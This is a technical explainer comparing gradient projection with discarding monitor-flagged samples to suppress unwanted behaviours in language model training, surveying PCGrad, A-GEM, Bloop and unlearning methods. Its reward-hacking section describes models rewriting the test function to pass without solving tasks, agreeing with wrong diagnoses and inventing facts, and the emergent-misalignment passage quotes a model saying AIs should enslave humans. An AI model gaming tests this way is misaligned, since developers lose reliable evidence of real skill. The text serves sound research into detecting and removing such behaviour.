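# Removing an Unwanted Behavior in Training: Gradient Projection versus Discarding Flagged Samples

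## Two ways to remove an unwanted behavior from a training update

Filtering and gradient projection are two ways to keep a language model from learning an unwanted behavior in its training data. In filtering, the developer discards every training sample that shows the behavior. This requires only a way to recognize those samples, but it also discards any useful skill the model could have learned from them. In gradient projection, the developer keeps each sample, computes the change it would make to the model, and subtracts the part that strengthens the behavior. The model can then still learn the useful skill, provided the developer knows fairly accurately which part to subtract.

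The problem comes up at every stage of training. Web text for pretraining, the first and longest stage, includes hazardous knowledge. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a narrower set of data, and the example answers can have a political slant or a malicious tone. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a scoring program rewards good attempts, but the model may get some of its best scores by cheating. In each case, a monitor (any detector, from a keyword rule to a second language model acting as judge) flags a sample, and the developer must decide what to do with it.

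### Gradients, updates and batches

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training consists of adjusting them. A loss function scores each sample. On ordinary text the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually come next. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for every parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew. A small move of all the parameters against their entries therefore lowers the loss. That move is the update:

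new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

Here η, the step size, is a small positive number.

A gradient is also an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. The dot product g·b of two arrows g and b is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive when the arrows point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Dividing the dot product by both arrows' lengths gives the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1.

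Each update normally uses a batch of samples. The batch loss is the average of the sample losses, so the batch gradient is the average of the sample gradients. The *Stochastic Gradient Descent* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives this as ∇f = (1/n) Σ ∇fᵢ. Filtering deletes the flagged sample's gradient from the sum, while projection replaces it with an edited version and leaves the other samples' gradients unchanged.

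A sample's gradient can also be scaled down instead of being kept whole or deleted. *Antibody* (2026), a defense for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, weights every sample's gradient and gives harmful samples smaller weights. Filtering is equivalent to giving a sample zero weight. But a weight can only change a gradient's length or reverse it, whereas projection can turn it, which is necessary to separate a skill from a behavior within a single sample. Methods that edit gradients in this way are called gradient surgery. They include gradient masking, which zeroes a sample's gradient for some parameters and leaves the rest unchanged.

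### The projection formula

Suppose the developer can write down a loss that falls as the behavior grows. The simplest choice is the ordinary text loss on a collection of examples that show the behavior: the lower it is, the more readily the model produces such text. Let b be the gradient of that loss and g the gradient of a flagged sample. The edited gradient is

g′ = g − (g·b / ‖b‖²) b

where ‖b‖ is the length of b. The fraction is a single number, the amount of b contained in g. Taking the dot product of both sides with b gives g′·b = g·b − g·b = 0, so what remains stands at right angles to b. Everything in g that was already at right angles to b survives untouched. The length of b cancels out, and only its direction matters. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced the operation under the name PCGrad, to stop tasks that share one network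 from undoing each other's progress.

Whether to apply the formula depends on the sign of g·b. Write L for the behavior's loss and θ for the parameters. *GRACE* (2026), a method for choosing reasoning data, derives the effect of one training step on another loss by Taylor expansion, and in the present notation the result is

L(θ − ηg) − L(θ) = −η (g·b) + terms of order η²

The developer should project b out of the gradient g only when g·b is positive, because the step would then lower the behavior's loss and so strengthen the behavior. When g·b is negative, the sample is already training the model away from the behavior, and projecting would remove that benefit.

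Many papers reverse the sign because they start from a loss to protect. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes b from a safety loss that should stay low, and projects a customer's gradient when the dot product is negative. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test and formula with a loss on general knowledge that the model should keep while it forgets something else. Some methods deliberately skip the test. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the component whatever its sign, to keep the model's weights along the chosen direction exactly where pretraining left them.

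Methods other than projection can also use the dot product. *GradShield* (2026) uses it to classify whole samples, counting a data point as harmful if its update would point against the gradient of a safety score. To save computation, the method calculates that gradient from one safety example, using the model before fine-tuning. A developer could then discard the samples classified as harmful.

### How far the guarantee reaches

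Projection keeps the behavior's loss unchanged only to first order in the step size η. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) derives a second-order remainder of ½η² g′ᵀHg′ for a projected step, where g′ is the projected gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the behavior's loss. Halving the step size cuts this remainder to a quarter but doubles the number of steps needed to travel the same distance, so the total drift over a training run falls only by about half.

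The direction b also goes out of date, because it is a gradient at one point in parameter space and training moves the model away from that point. Recomputing b at every step takes a lot of compute, so some methods store it and refresh it occasionally. *Two to Tango* (2026), which corrects fine-tuning updates with a reference gradient, states that the one-step decrease holds at the checkpoint where the method refreshed its direction, and that between refreshes the geometric relations hold only for the stored copy.

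Less obviously, an update can still affect the behavior even when the projected gradient is orthogonal to b. Most language model training uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's magnitude (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*). On the first step, this effectively keeps the sign of each entry and drops its size. Suppose b = (1, 2) and the projected gradient is (2, −1), so their dot product is zero. Adam's first step follows the signs, (1, −1), and its dot product with b is −1, a small push against the behavior. A projected gradient of (−2, 1) is also orthogonal to b, but Adam turns it into (−1, 1), which has a dot product of +1 with b and strengthens the behavior. Projecting the gradient before passing it to Adam is common practice, and Yu and colleagues recommend it,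 but the resulting update is generally no longer exactly orthogonal to b.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Real gradients have millions of entries or more, but an example with two is enough to show what goes right and wrong. The first entry represents the task and the second represents the unwanted behavior. Updating the model on a flagged sample with the gradient (2, 3) improves its skill at the task by 2 units and strengthens the behavior by 3.

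Discarding the sample removes both the unwanted 3 and the useful 2. With b pointing directly along the second axis, exact projection leaves (2, 0), the ideal outcome.

In practice the developer has to estimate b. Suppose the estimate is 20 degrees off and leans toward the task axis. As an arrow of length one, it is (0.34, 0.94). Its dot product with (2, 3) is 3.50, and subtracting 3.50 copies of it leaves (0.80, −0.29). The update now pushes slightly against the behavior, but it has also lost 60% of the task signal. If the estimate leans 20 degrees the other way, it is (−0.34, 0.94), the dot product is 2.14, and the subtraction leaves (2.73, 0.99). A third of the behavior remains, and the task signal has grown because the estimated direction contained a little of the task with its sign reversed.

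| Treatment of the flagged sample | Gradient left | Task signal kept | Behavior left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | (2, 3) | 100% | 100% |
| Filtering | (0, 0) | 0% | 0% |
| Exact projection | (2, 0) | 100% | 0% |
| Projection, 20° off toward the task | (0.80, −0.29) | 40% | slightly reversed |
| Projection, 20° off away from the task | (2.73, 0.99) | 137% | 33% |

If the error toward the task axis grows to about 34 degrees, the estimated direction coincides with the sample's own gradient. Projection then subtracts the whole gradient and leaves (0, 0). In this sense, projection has the same effect as filtering when the developer cannot distinguish the behavior from the sample that carries it.

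Such errors are hard to avoid because a developer estimates b from a limited number of examples. Xiao and colleagues note that gradients in their own setting are noisy, and they call the gradient they want to protect "an imperfect estimator".

The example exaggerates how closely a gradient lines up with the behavior axis. The cosine between (2, 3) and that axis is 0.83, but real gradients meet at much wider angles. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between a customer's fine-tuning gradient and their safety gradient as they raised the share of harmful examples in the customer's data. It was 0.02 with no harmful examples, −0.05 with a quarter and −0.16 when all the examples were harmful. Removing a component with a cosine of 0.16 shortens the gradient by just over 1%. Almost the whole gradient survives, which is good for the task. But this also means that a single safety direction accounts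 for only a small part of what harmful data does to a model, and only an experiment can show whether it is the part that matters.

When 5% to 25% of the training examples were harmful, Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to an average of 49% of harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning. SafeGrad, a gradient projection method, reduced this to 4%, compared with 23% for simply mixing safety examples into the data. However, SafeGrad also adds the safety gradient to every update and uses a richer safety loss than the mixing method, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to projection alone.

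### When some samples carry the behavior, and when all of them do

The choice between the two methods depends largely on whether the behavior is confined to a few samples. In a separable batch of four, for example, three samples are clean, each with gradient (2, 0), and one has the gradient (2, 3) from the worked example. The sum is (8, 3). Filtering leaves (6, 0), which is three quarters of the task signal and none of the behavior. If the developer then averages over the three remaining samples instead of four, the average task signal is the same as before, and the only drawback is a smaller and therefore noisier batch. Even that hardly matters if the flagged sample taught nothing about the task, as with a gradient of (0, 3). Projection adds little here and risks removing the wrong direction.

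In a mixed batch, all four samples have the gradient (2, 3), so their sum is (8, 12). A filter that catches every bad sample discards all four and leaves (0, 0), so no training happens. Exact projection removes only the second component and leaves (8, 0).

The best-known mixed case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data starts to misbehave broadly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security hole and no comment. A filter for insecure code would therefore discard the whole dataset. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks, as intended. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated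 to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

The developer would want to remove the intent the model perceives behind the code, rather than the code itself. Betley and colleagues conclude that this perceived intent causes the broad misbehavior, because similar code did not produce it when the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for example for teaching purposes. The difference appears in the first training step. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports the dot product between the first Adam step on a dataset and the gradient of a score for how strongly the model favors misaligned continuations. The first step on insecure code raised this score more than the first step on the same code with an educational framing. Across groups of test items, the dot product correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change in the score that training produced, and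 the slope was about the same at step 375 as at step 20. That is a respectable forecast for a quantity with only a first-order guarantee, though it leaves around 40% of the variation unexplained. The comparison between datasets also holds only when their content is the same, because other influences on the gradient outweigh intent when the content differs.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues write each example's gradient in the mixed case as the sum of a task part and an unwanted part. They call this a modeling assumption, and any use of projection on a mixed dataset requires it in some form. The two parts don't have to be orthogonal. If the task itself needs some movement along b, projecting out b will reduce skill somewhat, even if the estimate of b is perfect. The worked example avoids this only because it gives the task and the behavior separate axes.

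Both Gilligan-Lee and colleagues and Yi and colleagues fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a large weight matrix and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. The inner dimension of that product is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a correction of rank 8, which Yi and colleagues use, has 65,536 trainable numbers. Gradients shrink in the same proportion, so storing, comparing and editing them takes much less memory and computation.

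### Reward hacking and the GRPO advantage

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training samples, called rollouts, each of which is an attempt at a task. A program scores each rollout, and training makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in that scoring to get a high reward without doing what the designers intended. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses a coding environment in which the model can redefine the function that runs the tests on its answer, and so pass without solving the problem. It also uses a medical chat environment that gives partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and another environment that rewards biographies for their number of facts, which favors making facts up.

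Much of the work on this problem uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For every question the model produces a group of rollouts, and each rollout's advantage says how it did relative to the group:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. The update weights each rollout by its advantage, leaving aside some safeguards that limit the size of the change. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

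The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group of 16 rollouts, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, each passing rollout has an advantage of 1 if eight pass, but 3.9 if it is the only one. The strongest single push in a batch therefore tends to come from a lone success on a hard problem. If that success is a hack, the strongest push is toward hacking. If a monitor discards it, the other fifteen rollouts all have the same reward, so each has an advantage of zero.

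The sign test on g·b also has a practical use in reinforcement learning. When the model tries to cheat and fails, the rollout's reward is below its group's average, so its advantage is negative and its gradient pushes the model away from cheating. A monitor that reads only the text will still flag the rollout. Filtering then discards this useful gradient, and projection without the sign test removes the part that discourages cheating.

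Each rollout's advantage depends on the mean reward of its group, so removing one rollout before computing the mean changes the weights of the others. Ward and colleagues point out that the rollouts interact only at this stage. Once the advantages are fixed, the batch loss is a sum of one term per rollout, and a developer can edit each term separately. A third method, the penalty, changes the reward instead. It keeps the flagged rollout in the group and lowers its score, which usually makes its advantage negative.

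### What a monitor gets wrong

Filtering depends entirely on the monitor, and so does projection when the developer projects only flagged samples. If the monitor has low precision, meaning that a small share of the samples it flags show the behavior, filtering discards good samples. Recall is the share of samples with the behavior that the monitor flags, and low recall leaves bad samples in the batch at full strength.

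Precision depends on both the monitor and how common the behavior is. Wong and colleagues set their monitors' thresholds to flag 5% of clean validation samples. If such a monitor also catches 90% of hacks, then among 1,000 rollouts with 100 hacks it flags 90 hacks and 45 honest attempts, a precision of 67%. Early in training, with 10 hacks in 1,000 rollouts, it flags 9 hacks and about 50 honest attempts, and precision drops to 15%. A filter using this monitor would then discard mostly honest attempts, when the model has the most to learn from them.

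A wrong flag does less damage under projection, at least in principle. An honest sample with gradient (2, 0) passes through exact projection unchanged. With the estimate that leans 20 degrees toward the task, it becomes (1.77, −0.64) and loses 12% of its task component, whereas filtering would discard the whole sample. A missed sample is equally harmful under both methods. It also matters whether the misses follow a pattern. Ward and colleagues deliberately give their monitors blind spots, so the monitors can detect some forms of a hack but never others, which a single recall figure doesn't show.

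### Three questions for every case

The cases in the following sections differ in model, data and method, but the same three questions apply to each.

**Capability retention** compares a model's wanted skill after training with the intervention to its skill after training without it. In reinforcement learning, an ordinary unmonitored run is a poor baseline because a model that has learned to cheat may have stopped learning the task. Wong and colleagues therefore also train a model in the same environment with the loophole closed, and they test every model with the loophole disabled so that a cheat cannot pass as a solution. The score before training also matters. If a model solves 10% of problems before training, 30% after loophole-free training, and 25% after an intervention, it keeps 83% of the final score but only 75% of the possible gain. A task that is too easy cannot show which methods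 preserve capability better. The six methods that Yi and colleagues compare on sentiment classification, including the one with no defense, all average between 93.4% and 94.3% accuracy.

**Does the model still get a learning signal on hard tasks?** The intervention can remove useful gradient on some tasks, a problem called signal starvation that an overall score can hide. On hard tasks, honest successes are rare and a hack is the easiest way to a reward, so flags can be concentrated there even when the monitor makes no mistakes. Researchers can measure this directly by sorting tasks by difficulty and counting the samples or groups in each band that still contribute a nonzero gradient, or indirectly by checking the solve rate on the hard tasks alone.

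Leakage is any unwanted behavior that remains or returns after the intervention. Measuring it requires a different detector from the monitor used in training, because that monitor would miss the same samples again. Ward and colleagues count all forms of hacking, including those their monitor never flags. Yi and colleagues run 1,000 harmful prompts and have a separate safety model grade the answers. Tests for emergent misalignment must use questions from outside the training topic. An average hack rate can mislead, because it would be 20% if two of ten runs hacked on every problem and the other eight never did. Wong and colleagues instead report the share of runs that end in hacking, training every setup ten times with the data in a different order. They count a run as hacking if hacked responses outnumber correct ones or if the rate of correct responses falls below half the original model's.

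## PCGrad and the origins of gradient projection

Gradient projection entered deep learning largely through continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another without further training on the earlier ones. Ordinary updates for a new task tend to overwrite what the network learned before, so the early projection methods modify each update to preserve the old skills.

### Protecting old tasks

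In 2017 David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which stores some examples from every old task. Before each update, GEM computes the gradient gₖ of the loss on the stored examples of each old task k. It then replaces the new task's gradient g with the closest vector g̃ that satisfies

g̃·gₖ ≥ 0 for every old task k

To first order, a step along g̃ raises none of the old losses, though it may lower them. Finding g̃ requires solving a small optimization problem at every step. A-GEM, a 2018 version that needs less computation, imposes a single constraint on the average gradient of the old tasks. The solution is then the projection formula, applied only when the dot product is negative. Suppose the new task's gradient is (4, 0) and the old tasks' average gradient is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −4, so A-GEM changes (4, 0) to (2, 2), which is at right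 angles to (−1, 1).

Orthogonal Gradient Descent, which Mehrdad Farajtabar and colleagues introduced in 2019, is stricter. It stores gradients of the network's outputs on old examples and requires g̃·v = 0 for every stored direction v. This rules out movement along v even when it would help an old task.

Gradient Projection Memory (Gobinda Saha and colleagues, 2021) derives the constraint from each layer's inputs. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, so an update ΔW with ΔW x = 0 leaves the layer's output for x unchanged. After each task, the method finds the few directions that account for most of the layer's inputs and keeps later updates orthogonal to them. Every new task adds protected directions, which leaves fewer directions for learning the next one.

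### How PCGrad works

PCGrad is for tasks that a network learns at the same time, so there is no old task to protect from a new one. Every task's gradient may interfere with every other's. Yu and colleagues handle this in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each task's loss with respect to the shared parameters.
2. For each task i, go through the other tasks j in random order and take the dot product of gᵢ, as edited so far, with the original gⱼ.
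3. If the dot product is negative, subtract from gᵢ its component along gⱼ. Otherwise leave gᵢ alone.
4. Add up the edited gradients and pass the sum to the optimizer.

The plain sum of the earlier gradients, g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), is (3, 1). Its dot products with g₁ and g₂ are 12 and −2, so an update with step size η would lower the first task's loss by about 12η and raise the second's by about 2η. PCGrad changes g₁ to (2, 2) and g₂ to (0, 1). Their sum is (2, 3), whose dot products with the original gradients are 8 and 1, so both losses fall.

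With two tasks, the projected update raises neither loss, to first order. With three or more, a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, notes that the random order of the projections is particularly important in practice. It takes this as a hint that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may not always be right.

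### Conditions and results

Conflict alone doesn't justify editing gradients, because their plain sum is already the correct gradient of the combined loss. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict is harmful when two other conditions also hold, a combination they call the "tragic triad". One task's gradient must be much larger than the other's, so that it dominates the sum. The loss must also be highly curved, so that a step helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other task more, than their gradients predict.

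Yu and colleagues prove that, for two tasks with convex losses, PCGrad converges either to the lowest combined loss or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. The proof assumes a step size of at most 1/M, where M bounds how fast the combined gradient can change. When the gradients are exactly opposed, both projected gradients are zero and training stops, but Yu and colleagues expect the noise in batch gradients to prevent this.

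Their other theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step reaches a lower combined loss than a plain step. The cosine between the gradients must be at most −Φ, where

Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

is 1 for gradients of equal length and approaches 0 as their lengths diverge. In the example, the cosine is −0.71 and Φ is 0.63, so the pair qualifies. For such pairs, however, a small plain step lowers the combined loss at least as much as a small PCGrad step does (10η against 9η here). PCGrad gains its advantage only from large steps on a curved loss, and the theorem accordingly requires high curvature and a step size of at least 2/M. That is twice the largest step the convergence proof permits, so the two guarantees never cover the same step.

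PCGrad's experimental results looked strong in 2020. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it learned all ten tasks in the smaller benchmark and about 70% of the fifty in the larger one, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half in each. Separate models for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller benchmark and 15 million more on the larger. In image classification, with 20 groups of categories as tasks, adding PCGrad to an existing multi-task architecture raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. A version that changed only the gradients' lengths did much worse than PCGrad on Meta-World, which suggested that the gradients' direction was what mattered.

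### From protecting a task to removing a behavior

The researchers wanted the network to learn every task in these experiments. PCGrad was not designed to suppress behaviors, and a developer who gave it an unwanted behavior as an extra task would strengthen that behavior instead. If b is again the gradient of the behavior's loss, PCGrad would change a sample's gradient g only when g·b is negative, so it would leave unchanged exactly the samples that strengthen the behavior. It would also add b to the update, which would train the behavior directly.

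To remove a behavior, the developer has to reverse the sign test and leave b out of the sum. Unlearning methods such as Xiao and colleagues' don't need the reversal because they protect wanted knowledge. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) uses versions that skip the sign test.

### The case for fixed weights

PCGrad's update in the example, (2, 3), equals 1.25g₁ + 3g₂, so multiplying the first task's loss by 1.25 and the second's by 3 would have produced the same step. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove more generally that PCGrad is equivalent to reweighting the task losses, with weights that change at every step and, for three or more tasks, partly at random. It can therefore beat fixed weights only if changing the weights during training helps.

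Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, looked for that benefit and found none. They trained models to translate from English into French and one other language, using nine fixed weightings and six learning rates, for a total of 54 models per language pair. The best of these models form a curve of achievable trade-offs between the two languages. For French with Chinese or German, PCGrad and the other specialized methods matched points on this curve but never improved on it, and in most runs their implied weights barely changed. Romanian had only 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. For that pair, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results for both languages at once, while the specialized methods stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse.

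Xin and colleagues blame poorly tuned baselines for many of the gains in earlier papers. Changing which three learning rates a researcher tries moved the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. On CelebA, a dataset of faces with 40 attributes to classify, published error rates for PCGrad ranged from 8.69% to 10.01%. In their tests, its error rate was 9.35%, compared with 9.23% for fixed weights.

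Kurin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without tuning the weights. They gave every task equal weight and added standard regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. No specialized method consistently beat this on three image benchmarks or on Meta-World, where they also stabilized the training. They suspect that the ordinary baseline in the PCGrad paper did badly because it did not normalize rewards across tasks. Their CelebA comparison used only three runs per method, too few to rule out a small difference in performance. PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass through CelebA because it computes a separate gradient for each of the 40 tasks.

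The same criticism applies to removing a behavior. Projection replaces the sample's gradient g with g − cb, where c is the amount of b in g. This is the gradient of the sample's loss minus c times the behavior's loss. Projection therefore works like an extra training term against the behavior, with a weight set at every step to cancel the sample's effect on the behavior. A natural baseline is the same term with a fixed, tuned weight. Projection still has a practical advantage, since nobody has to tune the weight.

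### A theoretical reply

In principle, fixed weights cannot always reach every optimal trade-off between tasks. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) studies the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no task can improve without another getting worse. When every loss is convex, every point on the front can be reached with some choice of fixed weights. The paper shows that this generally fails in small two-layer linear networks whose shared layer has fewer units than there are tasks. The achievable outcomes then form several curved surfaces, and balanced outcomes can lie in the valleys where the surfaces meet, which minimizing a weighted sum of losses never reaches.

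They confirmed this on three robot-arm prediction tasks, using a network with a single shared unit. Across 100,000 random weightings, the solutions clustered around outcomes that favored one or two tasks, while MGDA, another specialized method, found balanced ones. But they did not test PCGrad, and they do not dispute Xin and colleagues' experiments. The limit disappears when the network is large enough to fit every task at once, since all weightings then lead to the same best outcome. How much the limit matters for a large language model depends on whether the tasks compete for capacity.

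### Bloop and the problem of noisy directions

At Apple, Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Careful with that Scalpel*, identified a different weakness in PCGrad and proposed a method called Bloop to fix it. Bloop has a main loss and a less important auxiliary loss. It always removes from the auxiliary gradient the part that lies along the main gradient, whatever the sign of the dot product:

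d = g_main + λ (g_aux − (g_aux·m / ‖m‖²) m)

Here d is the gradient Bloop passes to the optimizer, λ sets the importance of the auxiliary loss, and m is a running average of recent main gradients. If m equals the current main gradient, the main loss falls as fast, to first order, as it would without the auxiliary loss. The gradients from the earlier example show how this differs from the other rules:

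| Rule | Resulting gradient | Change in task 1's loss | Change in task 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | −12η | +2η |
| A-GEM, protecting task 2 | (2, 2) | −8η | 0 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | −8η | −1η |
| Bloop, with task 1 as main and λ = 1 | (4, 1) | −16η | +3η |

The running average is needed because a gradient from one batch is mostly noise. Hsieh and colleagues calculate that when the noise is much larger than the true main gradient, projecting against the batch gradient removes, on average, only 1/p of the auxiliary gradient, where p is the number of parameters. In a model with a million parameters, that is a millionth. This fits their experiments, in which PCGrad behaved almost exactly like a plain weighted sum. A developer who estimates a behavior's direction from one small batch at a time faces the same problem. But if the average covers too many steps, the direction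 goes out of date, and Bloop did badly when its average moved too slowly.

Experiments with Bloop also challenge the case for fixed weights. Hsieh and colleagues compared it with weighted sums of the losses over a range of λ. Bloop achieved better trade-offs in language modeling and translation, where the main loss came from a large general dataset and the auxiliary loss from a small specialized one. The improvement was slight on one image task and absent on another. However, Hsieh and colleagues used optimizer settings that suited the main loss alone and did not retune them for each weighting, the kind of shortcut Xin and colleagues warn about.

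### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

PCGrad's early advantage has not reappeared in recent results. Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* that methods for resolving conflicts match or beat ordinary training, but their figures for PCGrad are less favorable. On their version of the fifty Meta-World tasks, PCGrad succeeded 59.7% of the time and ordinary training 63.3%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On the harder of two robot-parkour benchmarks, PCGrad was slightly ahead, at 56.0% against 54.5%. FAMO, which only adjusts the task weights, reached 74.5% on the Meta-World tasks.

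Joshi and colleagues found gradient conflict mainly in the critic, a network that predicts future reward, and saw no similar conflict in the network that chooses actions. GRPO, which has no critic, also reached 74.5% without any special treatment of conflicts. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), Yu and colleagues probably used a version of Meta-World that is no longer available, which makes their 2020 scores hard to check.

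Results in supervised learning are similar. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports a loss of 4.19 with PCGrad and 4.20 with plain joint training on one forecasting dataset, and a worse result with PCGrad on a chemistry dataset. Training related tasks in separate groups lowered the forecasting loss to 3.89. *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) reports a result more favorable to PCGrad. Its best method for selecting training data gained 10.5% with PCGrad and 8.2% without it, but both gains are apparently relative to random selection, so they provide little evidence about tuned weights.

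*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) gives a simple reason why PCGrad often changes so little. When two gradients are nearly at right angles, PCGrad has almost nothing to project away, so the update is close to the plain sum. If one gradient is also much larger than the other, it still dominates the update. The small cosines that Yi and colleagues measured are close to the right-angle case.

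The remaining argument for adaptive methods is mostly convenience. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts that fixed weights do as well or better in practice and treats the computation needed to find them as the open problem, which it tries to solve within a single training run. PCGrad needs no such search, but it must compute a separate gradient for each task at every step. *CRLoMTL* (2026), which proposes another way to resolve conflicts, identifies this extra computation as a key obstacle to using such methods at scale.

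## Projected gradients in language model unlearning

Unlearning applies gradient projection after training, to remove something a model has already learned, such as private data, a copyrighted book or hazardous biology. The developer assembles a forget set of data whose influence should be removed and a retain set of data whose influence should be kept. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), defines the ideal result as the model that retraining from scratch without the forget set would produce. This is the same as discarding flagged samples, except that the model has already been trained once, and for a large model it takes about as much compute as the original training. Most unlearning methods therefore try to approximate this result with a short series of updates to the existing model.

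### Forgetting and retaining as two objectives

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a text. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set, which makes the model less and less likely to produce the texts in it.

Gradient ascent on the forget set damages the model for two reasons. First, the log-probability of the text has no lower limit, so the updates keep lowering it long after the model has stopped producing the text. Second, the forget set is also ordinary language. Xiao and colleagues point out that its gradient can contain components for general linguistic competence, and ascent reverses those too.

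In *GRU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They started from a version of the open 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B that had learned all the authors, and tried to make it forget 5% of them. The model's utility score, which covers the remaining invented authors, real authors and facts about the world, fell from 0.63 to 0.00.

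One remedy, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set, so the total loss becomes

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

where λ is a fixed weight. In practice the forget term tends to dominate the updates. Another remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), puts a floor under the forget loss:

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p₀ is the text's probability before unlearning and β is a constant. Differentiating gives the gradient from ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = p/p₀. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as the text becomes less likely. With β = 1, it is 0.18 once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value. NPO therefore weakens the harmful updates but, unlike projection, doesn't change their direction. In the same test, it left the Llama model with a utility of 0.49.

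### The projection step

GRU, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, works with any forget loss that falls as the model forgets. Each update has five steps:

1. Compute g_f, the gradient of the forget loss on a batch from the forget set.
2. Compute g_r, the gradient of the ordinary text loss on a batch from the retain set.
3. Update a running average of the retain gradients, m ← (1 − γ)m + γg_r.
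4. If g_f·m is negative, project m out of g_f. Otherwise leave it alone.
5. Shorten the result if its length exceeds a limit τ, and update the model with it.

Step 4 applies A-GEM's rule, treating forgetting as the new task. GRU uses the retain gradient only to limit the direction of the forget gradient, whereas PCGrad also edits the retain gradient and adds it to the update.

The length limit alone did not preserve the model's utility. In an ablation on the same TOFU task, gradient ascent with only the limit ended with a utility of 0.00, while full GRU kept 0.51. The value of the running average is less clear. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.99, which makes the average almost ignore earlier batches, raised utility from 0.45 to 0.58 and made forgetting only slightly worse. The retain gradient therefore protected the model better when it came almost entirely from the current batch, despite the extra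 noise. This differs from the experience with Bloop, which uses averaging because single-batch gradients are noisy.

### Whole-model, module-by-module and per-sample projection

GRU treats all the model's parameters as one long vector. Xiao and colleagues instead check for a conflict and project separately in each module, such as a single weight matrix. Suppose the dot product of the two gradients is −3 in one module and +4 in another. The total is +1, so whole-model projection makes no change, and the first module's update harms retention. Module-by-module projection removes the conflict in the first module and leaves the second module's gradient unchanged. If the dot products are −4 and +3, whole-model projection changes the gradient in both modules, although only the first has a conflict.

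Their own method, SAGO, compares the two gradients one parameter at a time. It uses the forget gradient's entry where the signs match and the retain gradient's entry where they differ. For example, if g_f = (3, −2) and g_r = (1, 1), the dot product is +1, so projection leaves the gradients unchanged and their sum is (4, −1), whose second entry works against retention. SAGO gives (3, 1), in which both entries have the same sign as the retain gradient's.

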